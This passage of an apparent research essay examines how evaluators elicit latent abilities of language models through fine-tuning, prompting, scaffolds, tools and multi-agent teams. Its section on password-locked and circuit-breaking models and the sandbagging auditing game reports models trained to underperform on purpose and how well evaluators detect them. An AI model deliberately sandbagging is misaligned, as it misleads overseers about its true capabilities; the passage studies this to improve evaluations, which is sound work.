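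David and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, compressed them, and looked for the smallest file that still kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The result depended on the model as well as the training data, which is what we'd expect if some models already know more than others. But keeping the improvement from maths training took 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in maths. If fewer bits meant more latent ability, the maths model should have needed fewer. Their measure differs from EDL because it concerns the storage of a finished adapter rather than the information in the training answers, but the result is still a good reason not to rank two models' latent abilities by bit counts alone.

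### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Most elicitation experiments are limited because nobody knows what the model could do at its best. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Since they could use the password to see the model's full performance, they knew how much there was to recover.

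They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For word-by-word translation from French, they would allow a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator but not one that contains a French dictionary. This rule would also exclude the formula sheet that Harding and Sharadin's definition allows.

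On programming and maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer is more informative and harder to memorise. This fits the arithmetic of EDL, because the letter of the correct option carries about 2 bits if the model has no idea which of four options is right, while a whole program can carry far more.

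Training on one area of maths also recovered performance in the others, and to some extent this worked even when each area had its own password. However, training on a subject that had never been locked did little to recover performance in the locked ones. An evaluator worried about a particular ability should therefore train on examples of that ability, or at least of another ability hidden in the same way.

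The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples were used. This is worrying for the most dangerous abilities, because an evaluator may have no expert who can write a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities relied on fine-tuning with examples from an earlier Claude, so those tests could have missed something because the examples were too weak.

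If evaluators don't have good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the model writes many answers, the researchers train it on the best ones, and they repeat the process. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes in code. It did worse in maths when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Li and Liu describe the same limit, which is that training can make a rare success common only if it turns up at least occasionally.

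Prompting mostly failed on these models. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help, and the prompts that worked contained something very close to the password. Other locked models gave different results, so these failures aren't enough to conclude that fine-tuning is the stronger method.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on locked versions of Mistral, a small open model. Some versions had an ordinary password lock, and others had a lock based on *circuit-breaking*, a training technique that disrupts the model's internal activity when it attempts certain tasks, which should be harder to undo. "Prefilling" means writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

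| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-tuned | Circuit-breaking, base model | Circuit-breaking, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Both prompting methods beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models, but fine-tuning did better on the instruction-tuned model with circuit-breaking. The fine-tuning scores varied a lot from run to run (by about 17 points in one case), so choosing the settings more carefully might have improved them. Still, an evaluator working to a deadline could easily have chosen the same settings, and would have reported 28% for a model that could reach at least 58%.

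An approach that fails at first can also work later. Hofstätter and colleagues, who had released a set of locked models, found that steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) did not bring out the hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tried a different way of changing the internal activity of the same models. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral, though only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. It would have been a mistake to extend the earlier result beyond the particular steering methods that Hofstätter and colleagues had tried.

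The most realistic test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, and another team tried to identify those models. Prompting was unreliable. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but training on other tasks did not. This agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found.

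Some of the honest models also improved after that single example. For Taylor and colleagues this was a false alarm, because a jump in the score no longer proved that a model had been hiding something. The false alarm matters less when the question is whether a model has latent ability. If one example sharply raises an honest model's score, the model probably had some unused ability that an attacker could bring out in the same way. The evaluator should count that ability whether or not anyone hid it.

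All these experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. In most of them, the researchers trained the model to do the task well shortly before hiding the ability, so the good behaviour was still easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a toy task and very small models. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning. They still needed few examples, but natural latent abilities may be harder to elicit than the hidden abilities in either group.

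Locked models also test for only one kind of error, which is failing to elicit an ability the model has. A method could also teach a model a new ability that researchers mistake for a latent one. To test for this, researchers need models they know lack the ability, such as ones trained on data with the relevant subject filtered out.

### Where counting bits stops working

EDL depends on how the evaluator trains the model, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented case, one example brought the loss from 2 bits down to 0.2. Suppose the evaluator makes each training step smaller, so that the loss falls evenly over ten examples instead. EDL rises from 1.8 bits to 9.9, and EDL per example now increases over the first ten examples, as it would in teaching, even though the model knew just as much to begin with. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore only make sense if the training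 procedure stays the same, and even then, the procedure may suit one model much better than another.

An evaluator could try many procedures and keep the smallest count that still gives good performance. I think this is sensible for safety, since an attacker would also look for the easiest method. But EDL then becomes an upper limit, like the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report. A small value is good evidence that an ability is easy to bring out, but a large one might mean only that nobody has found the right training method yet.

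EDL can also hide a dangerous gain because it averages improvement across all the questions in a test. A rule that matters for 1% of the questions contributes only about 1% of its effect. A model could learn the one step it was missing in the design of a weapon and show almost no change in EDL on a general chemistry test. Evaluators therefore have to choose questions that concentrate on the ability they are worried about.

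The current theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which each question comes with a correct answer, so it leaves out much of what developers now do after pretraining. Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and other kinds of training would need further work. Because EDL relies on supervised fine-tuning, it also needs good example answers. If the answers in the training set are mediocre, EDL measures how much the model learned about giving mediocre answers.

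Finally, EDL can't measure what tools and documents contribute, because they don't change the weights. Krohn-Grimberghe raised GLM-4.7's score by pasting a reference page into its prompt, without any training, so there was no EDL to calculate. The measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose would work better here because it counts the text of a prompt, but it doesn't count existing software libraries. If someone had already published a library of medical calculators, a short program that called it would appear to add almost no information, even if the library did every calculation. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model doesn't help to estimate what it could do with tools.

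## Do prompts and scaffolds only surface what is already there?

Prompts and scaffolds don't change a model's weights, so we can't measure their contribution by counting the bits that training adds. There is a simple argument that they contribute nothing new. A basic scaffold sends text to the model, adds the reply to a file, and sends the file back. A clerk who knew nothing about the task could do the same by copying and pasting. If the model solves the problem, every idea in the solution came from the model, so the ability must already have been in its weights.

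The argument works for a clerk who only copies, but real scaffolds do more. They let the model take extra steps and keep notes, discard answers that fail a check, pass on advice from the prompt writer, and sometimes run a thousand copies of the model at once. Any of these might supply something the weights lack.

### Taking out the task knowledge

One way to find out is to swap in a generic scaffold, meaning one that contains nothing about this particular task, while keeping the model, tools and budget the same. If B is the model's score without help, G its score with the generic scaffold and T its score with the specialised one, the share of the improvement that survives the swap is

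(G − B) / (T − B)

Khandekar and colleagues' tests of medical calculations give a rough example. GPT-4 gained 30 points, about 17 from written reasoning and the other 13 from a worked example. An instruction to reason in writing would suit almost any task, so about 57% of the improvement needed no medical content. The worked example may have supplied knowledge that GPT-4 lacked, or helped it recall something it had learned.

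If a generic scaffold does as well as the specialised one, the task knowledge in the specialised scaffold wasn't needed, but a generic scaffold that does worse may just be a bad one, so an evaluator should try several. It also helps to run the specialised scaffold with a much weaker model. If that model does nearly as well as the original, most of the ability is probably in the scaffold.

### More steps and more room for notes

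Most language models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The layers run one after another, so a single pass has a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives the model a list of swaps. The effect of each swap depends on where the previous swap left the ball. A model that must answer immediately has the same number of layers to track ten thousand swaps as it has to track ten.

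*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much written steps help. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its width can grow with the input. Following the ball is outside this class if some widely believed conjectures are true. The paper gives these results for an input of n tokens:

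| Written steps | What a transformer with ideal weights can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| In proportion to n | Anything that needs one update of a fixed set of states per token, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

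For a question of 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten steps, too few to record the ball's position after each swap. The proof for longer outputs builds a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token the transformer writes records one move of the machine, and it uses its earlier tokens to work out what is currently in the machine's memory.

The theorems concern what a transformer could do with some choice of weights, which training might never find. They also assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier text) and small changes to the usual design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result somewhat closer to practice, about transformers that could learn a rule from examples of limited length and then apply it to longer ones. Even these transformers can carry out any computation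 if they can write out enough steps.

Not every model already has every ability. A Turing machine with a small table of rules can also compute anything computable if someone writes the right program on its tape, but we wouldn't say that the table already contains the ability to play chess. Whether an ability is latent in a model depends on where the program came from. If a model writes down the ball's position after every swap without being told to, both the method and the individual steps come from its weights, and the scaffold only provides room to write. The ability is then latent, given a large enough token budget. If a person has to explain the method in the prompt, some of the ability may come from that person.

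In the theory, the model can look back over everything it has written. Real models have a *context window*, a limit on how much text they can take in at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example. A model with a fixed window can distinguish only a finite number of inputs, so some long computations are impossible for it however many steps it takes. A scaffold can remove this limit by saving the model's notes in files and letting it read them later. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Schuurmans (2023) with an earlier result on a transformer with outside memory of this kind.

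A recent mathematics project needed far more memory than any context window provides. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of agents (copies of a model that a scaffold lets act step by step) wrote out a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, enough to fill a window of 256,000 tokens more than 23,000 times.

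Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for writing computer-checked mathematics. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can see what is ready to prove next. It also stores a plain description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work. The agents produced the mathematics stored there, but they couldn't organise it well enough without the platform. The ability therefore belonged to the agents and the platform together, and an evaluator who had stopped after the early attempts would have reported that the model couldn't do the work.

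### Choosing the right answer

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if something can pick out a success. This might be software tests, a proof checker like Lean, or another model trained to rate answers.

A checker that makes a single choice among k answers contributes at most log₂ k bits of information, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 attempts and 10 bits for 1,000. A working program of several hundred lines contains far more than that, so if one of 100 attempts is such a program, nearly all the information in it came from the model.

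A checker that chooses at every step can contribute much more. In METR's most elaborate scaffold for GPT-4, the model proposed eight actions at a time, and a second model picked one. Each choice supplies up to 3 bits of information, so the choices in a 50-step task could supply up to 150 bits. That would be enough to guide a model through a sequence of actions it would almost never have taken alone. The second model had also learned from 8,947 human ratings of actions, so some of its judgement came from people.

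The number of bits doesn't show whether the model already had the information, though. Suppose a model suggests 100 drug molecules and a laboratory finds the one that works. The laboratory has supplied fewer than 7 bits, but they may be information the model didn't have and couldn't have worked out. Lean, by contrast, contains the rules of logic but no proof of the theorem, so a model that knew those rules could in principle check a proof itself, although it would make more mistakes. When a model uses an outside checker, the ability to recognise a good answer is at least partly in the checker, while the ability to propose one is in the weights.

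An evaluator can measure how much the checker contributes by removing it and letting the model choose among its own answers. When Chen and colleagues did this with Codex-S, its score fell by 33 points.

### Advice in the prompt

If a person writes a prompt containing knowledge the model never learned, the person has added that knowledge to the system. The model must still be able to apply it, so the resulting ability again comes from both the model and the scaffold.

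It is often hard to tell whether the model needed the advice. During the 11-day run, Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told the agents what to work on, for example to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". These instructions didn't teach the model any new mathematics, since Mazur's theorem is well known. But deciding what to do next is a large part of a long project, and the earlier agents had failed because they lost track of what to do next.

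Worked examples can also teach a model less than they appear to. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites experiments in which examples with wrong reasoning still improved the model's answers. Wrong reasoning can't teach the right method, so the examples probably helped by getting the model to write out its steps.

This suggests a more precise swap. Khandekar and colleagues' worked example raised GPT-4's score on diagnostic rules by 25 points. Researchers could replace it with an equally long example of a different rule. Any improvement that remained would be due to the format, and the rest to the medical content.

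### A thousand copies

In principle, one copy of a model with good notes and enough time could do anything a team of identical copies can, by taking each member's turn in order. But it can take far longer, so whether the ability is accessible to a single copy depends on the deadline. Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours, and one agent taking all their turns might have needed more than three years.

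Copies of one model also tend to think alike, so a bigger team adds little new knowledge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 chose the same name for their code branch.

In another experiment, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 in 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the team's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found roughly the same number per token, so the team's main advantage seems to have been its freedom to choose where to look.

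Dividing a task among agents can make the result worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split among them. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of a stronger model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%.

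Teamwork appears to depend more on the weights than on the prompts. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a game and tried three kinds of instructions: a simple request to work together, a list of roles, and a hierarchy with one agent as chief executive. The choice of model affected coordination more than the instructions, which made little difference. Teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but many conflicted and were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams got most of their changes accepted, mainly because agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 teams shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Better coordination didn't produce better games, which were bad in every case.

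### The Fermat proof without its special platform

The repeat of the Fermat proof closely resembles the test of swapping in a generic scaffold. Anthropic replaced both Prove2Me and the researcher's instructions with general-purpose tools for the agents (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

| | The 11-day run | The repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A research model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
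| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared memory | Prove2Me | An ordinary database and a shared code store |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional | None |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. One agent led the other 999 and assigned them parts of the proof. The only parts of this arrangement specific to mathematics were Lean and its library, which the first team also had. So the newer model didn't need a mathematical platform, at least with this much other help.

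The agents had considerable other help. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also gave them a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is one of the hardest parts of planning a long proof, so some of the task knowledge had moved from the platform into the instructions.

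The newer model and the larger team also make it impossible to tell how much Prove2Me contributed. A cleaner experiment would run both models with both scaffolds, with the same number of agents and starting material. Another run without the milestones and lemmas would show whether the agents could plan the proof themselves. If they succeeded with only a database and a statement of the theorem, the mathematical ability would clearly come from the weights, along with whatever Lean and its library provide.

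Martin also describes a problem that an evaluator could easily mistake for a lack of ability. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine fixed this without any change to the model.

### How much scaffolds have improved scores

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a school maths test may not mean the same as ten points on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues converted such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement.

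The researchers add the enhancement to a model trained with computation C and record its score. They then estimate the computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the enhanced model matches one trained without it on five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, so they could often give only a minimum for the gain. For example, if an enhanced model beats an ordinary one trained with ten times the computation, the gain must be more than 10.

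| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| A trained checker choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on one maths test | 200 times |

These numbers show that scaffolding could improve results as much as a far more expensive training run, at least on tests that suited it, but they don't show where the ability came from. Pasting a test's answers into the prompt would also produce an enormous compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues warn that most enhancements help with a narrower range of tasks than extra training does, and that nobody knew how large the combined gain from several of them would be.

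METR found much smaller gains in 2024, when its own improvements to GPT-4 added only eight points, which could have been chance. OpenAI's post-training had a far larger effect, about as large as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. Two publicly available scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a scaffold can also hide a model's ability.

### A controlled comparison

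*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a plan, carries it out, and then judges the answer and decides whether to continue. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes one plan and follows it from a fresh prompt. The prompts for the two planning scaffolds contain general advice, such as not repeating failed actions, but nothing about the subjects of the questions.

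These percentages of correct answers on Level 2 exclude attempts that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 1 |
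| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 4 |

Opus gained 28 points from the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the largest difference in the study. Part of this may be due to the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point figure also omits the attempts that the fault interrupted. If those count as failures, the gain is 14 points. The fault tended to occur after the software had shortened a long record of earlier steps, so the omitted attempts were probably harder than average and 28 is probably too high.

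The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the last column is the best evidence of the effect of structure alone. Only the gaps for Haiku and Gemini are clearly larger than chance would explain. Haiku did much better with a rater, but Gemini did better with one plan and no rater. An evaluator who used the same scaffold for both would have underestimated one of them.

Extra computation can't easily explain the benefit of planning. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and wrote 4,800 tokens per attempt, compared with about 9 calls and 3,100 tokens for the planner-actor-rater scaffold. After a tool error, the planning scaffolds still reached a correct answer in 57% and 51% of attempts, compared with 38% for ReAct. The planner, actor and rater were all the same model, and the prompts contained no task knowledge, so the difference between the planning scaffolds reflects abilities that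 were already in the weights.

Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode turned off, mainly to control costs. A separate planning step may have substituted for reasoning the models would normally do, so these scaffolds could help less in ordinary use.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did shrink across the three Claude models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions it stayed large, at 26, 22 and 28 points. But these figures include ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, the gap on the harder questions fell from 26 points for Haiku to 1 for Opus. The choice of planning scaffold seems to matter less for a strong Claude model, but the model may still do much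 worse without one.

Some gains disappear from measurements because developers build the technique behind them into the model. Written reasoning began as a prompting technique, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models use it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that run their layers repeatedly, which would let them take more sequential steps without writing anything down. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models trained for teamwork would likewise replace teams built from elaborate prompts. Anthropic's game experiment fits this prediction, since changing the model had much more effect than changing the instructions.

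Better models can also get more out of the same scaffold. Davidson and colleagues observe that written reasoning usually helps larger models more, and that many enhancements don't work until a model is large enough.

Selection by a checker shows how both trends can be true. Suppose a perfect checker can examine 1,000 independent attempts at a task.

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance with 1,000 checked attempts | Gain in percentage points |
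|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 63 |
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 50 |
| 9 in 10 | Almost 100% | 10 |

The checker barely helps when a task is far too hard for the model, helps most when the task is just out of reach, and helps less once the model can do the task alone. On a fixed set of questions, the gain will therefore rise and then shrink as models improve. But each new model also brings harder tasks within range, where the checker can help a lot. The same is probably true of memory and planning, which would explain why Starace saw the gaps close on GAIA's easier questions but not on the harder ones. Evaluators who measure scaffold gains on tasks a model already does well will tend to underestimate how much a scaffold could help with dangerous tasks the model narrowly fails.

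## What do tools and retrieved documents add that the weights lack?

It is often hard to tell whether a scaffold that rearranges a model's own output has added anything new to the system. This should be easier to tell with tools and documents, because they clearly bring in something from outside. That may be computation, information, a specialist model's predictions, or access that lets the model act.

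For the kidney patient, a calculator adds computation, since the model already has the formula and the numbers. A formula sheet adds information that the model might never have worked out, however long it reasoned. A specialist model trained on thousands of kidney scans would add predictions based on data the language model never had. Permission to order another blood test would let the system act, and the test would also produce a new measurement. Many tools do more than one of these things, as the clinical calculators with built-in formulas did.

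### A proof from guessing

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives what it describes as the first formal proof that tools expand what a language model can do. It compares a model that can only write text with the same model when it can also call an outside program and receive the result.

The task is to find H(x), where H is a *random oracle*. This is an imaginary black box that answers each new question with a random string of m bits, and gives the same string again if anyone repeats the question. A model with access to the box just asks. A model without access has to guess, and guesses right with probability 2^(−m). So if the system with the tool writes a complete correct solution with probability P, the text-only model does so with probability

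P × 2^(−m)

The text-only model succeeds about a thousandth as often for a 10-bit string, and about 10^77 times less often for a 256-bit string. However low we set the threshold for a solution to count as within reach (the ε that Wu and colleagues use), the text-only model's chance of success will fall below it if the string is long enough.

The theorem also states that adding a tool loses nothing, because the system can always answer without calling it. This half of the proof is weaker, because Lin and Xu show only that every text-only solution keeps a probability above zero, while the theorem requires that probability to stay above ε. A model that uses some of its attempts for tool calls may write the text-only solution less often than before.

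Lin and Xu present the random oracle in their proof as an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which scrambles any input into 256 bits. But SHA-256 follows a public recipe, so a model that knows the recipe could in principle work through it in writing instead of guessing. Nobody can work out a random oracle's answers, which are pure information, like the company's random password. The proof therefore applies better to documents than to calculators, and Lin and Xu extend it to search engines in an appendix. The model's chance of producing a retrieved passage by luck shrinks exponentially with the amount of information in the passage that the model lacks.

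By the same reasoning, a formula sheet adds the most when the kidney formula was not in the model's training data, because the model then has almost no chance of guessing it. If the model only has to choose between the 2009 and 2021 versions, it already has an even chance of being right, and the sheet can at most double that chance.

### The cost of writing everything out

Lin and Xu make a separate argument about computation, based on length. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. A Python loop that does this can be written in a few dozen tokens, however many numbers there are. A model working in text has to write something for each number. At ten tokens per number, that comes to 100 million tokens, about 6,000 times the response limit in their experiments.

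A strategy is in a model's *feasible support* under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of writing at least one complete solution that uses the strategy and takes no more than B tokens. The count includes the prompt, the model's own text, and everything that passes to and from the tool. Two solutions use the same strategy if they follow the same core algorithm, even in different words. The theorem is that for any budget, there is a problem size at which the written-out version of an algorithm no longer fits but the program still does.

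This seems right for loops, but some of the savings are smaller than they look. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single short command can solve. But the table of coefficients contains a million numbers, so the saving disappears if the model has to type them in instead of loading them from a file.

The theorem also counts strategies rather than answers, which are what people usually care about. A text-only model may have no room to run one algorithm but still reach the answer by a shorter route. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time won't fit in a normal response, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line.

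Token budgets have also grown a lot. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens, enough to run the ten-million-number check 60 times. Reliability would then be a bigger obstacle than length. A model that made one mistake per million numbers would check all ten million correctly about once in 22,000 tries. The definition of feasible support doesn't account for reliability, because any chance above zero is enough. Even UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks every token at random, gains feasible support when connected to Python, since it might type the right program by luck. So the theorem is true of the model and Python together, but it doesn't show whether the model can program.

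### What Python changed in practice

Lin and Xu tested their argument on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems to train it to reason with a Python interpreter, then compared it with the original model working in text. They tested both on two years of problems from AIME, an American school competition, and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH. The figures are the percentages of problems solved at least once.

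| Attempts at each problem | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with Python | Omni-MATH, text only | Omni-MATH, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 72.6 | 87.9 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| 64 | 79.8 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 78.0 |
| 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

On Omni-MATH, eight attempts with Python were as good as 256 without it. After 256 attempts, the system with Python had solved about 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, but had failed on 1.8% that the text-only model did solve.

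The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python, because the model with Python had extra training and the text-only model didn't. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version by the same method but left it out of the comparison at 256 attempts. They cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on text improved a model's first attempt, but the original model did better when both had many attempts. Here the original model didn't catch up, which makes Python the more likely cause of the gap. Results for the trained text-only model at 256 attempts would have been much better evidence.

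Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helped only with problems that are mostly calculation. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how easily a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Python helped most where an algorithm applied directly, but an advantage of about nine points remained on the problems that depended most on abstract reasoning. On one of these problems, the model used Python to test a guess on a few cases before attempting a proof. The extra training could explain some of the nine-point advantage.

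### The model still has to make the call

The proof doesn't show that the model itself has gained an ability. In the random-oracle task, the box supplies the answer, and it would do the same for a person who typed in the question. The model has to recognise that it needs the box, ask the right question, and use the reply. If it makes the right call with probability c and then uses the result correctly with probability u, the system succeeds with probability c × u. Both probabilities depend on the weights, and if c is close to zero, even a perfect tool adds almost nothing.

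Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, found models in almost exactly this position. They gave two Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length in text access to Python, then trained them to use it, first on worked examples from a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of correct answers on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems.

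| Model | Before training, no Python | Before training, Python offered | After training, no Python | After training, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 54.3 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| 30 billion parameters | 66.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 | 82.5 |

Before training, the smaller model called Python an average of 0.07 times per attempt, and the larger one almost never called it. Both models still scored lower with Python available, so the offer alone seems to have disrupted their reasoning. After training, Python raised the smaller model's score by 12.8 points and the larger model's by 11.5. The smaller model with Python also matched the larger one without it. An evaluator who tested the models with Python before training would have concluded that it was useless or even harmful.

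On one counting problem, the larger model reasoned its way to 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then called Python once, using the same mistaken assumptions, and the program rounded the result down to 75. The trained version used Python throughout and got the correct answer, 88. But more calls don't necessarily help. When Lin and Xu trained one version of their model to call Python earlier and more often, its average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3 with no clear change in accuracy. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists too few calls, too many calls, and overthinking the results as typical faults.

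Testing a model without its tool can also understate what the model can do alone. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on examples that used Python, its text-only score fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs it couldn't run and made up their outputs. Adding text-only examples to the training recovered most of the loss. To measure what the weights can do without a tool, an evaluator therefore needs a version of the model that has been trained to work without one.

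### When the model writes its own tool

One of Lin and Xu's problems concerns polygons with m sides of one length and n sides of another, drawn inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. It asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model worked out that a pair qualifies if this equation has a solution with x between 0 and 1, other than ½:

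m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then wrote a short program to test all 10,000 pairs, and the program counted 940.

Python has no built-in command for this problem. It supplied loops and basic mathematical functions and ran them quickly and without errors, but the equation and the plan came from the weights. The ability is therefore partly latent and partly added. An evaluator could check this by removing Python and lowering the limit from 100 to 8, which leaves only 64 pairs to work through in writing. If the model solves the small version and fails only on the large one, it already has the method but lacks the room to work through every pair.

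The problem can also be solved without a program, because the polygon exists exactly when one number is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. Python let the model succeed without finding this shortcut, so the interpreter can make up for missing ideas as well as slow arithmetic.

When a model calls a ready-made library, more of the ability comes from outside than when it writes the method itself. To solve 1,000 equations, it needs to know the name of a command, but other people devised the method and wrote the code. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by removing the libraries and leaving a bare interpreter. If the system still succeeds, the model could write the method itself.

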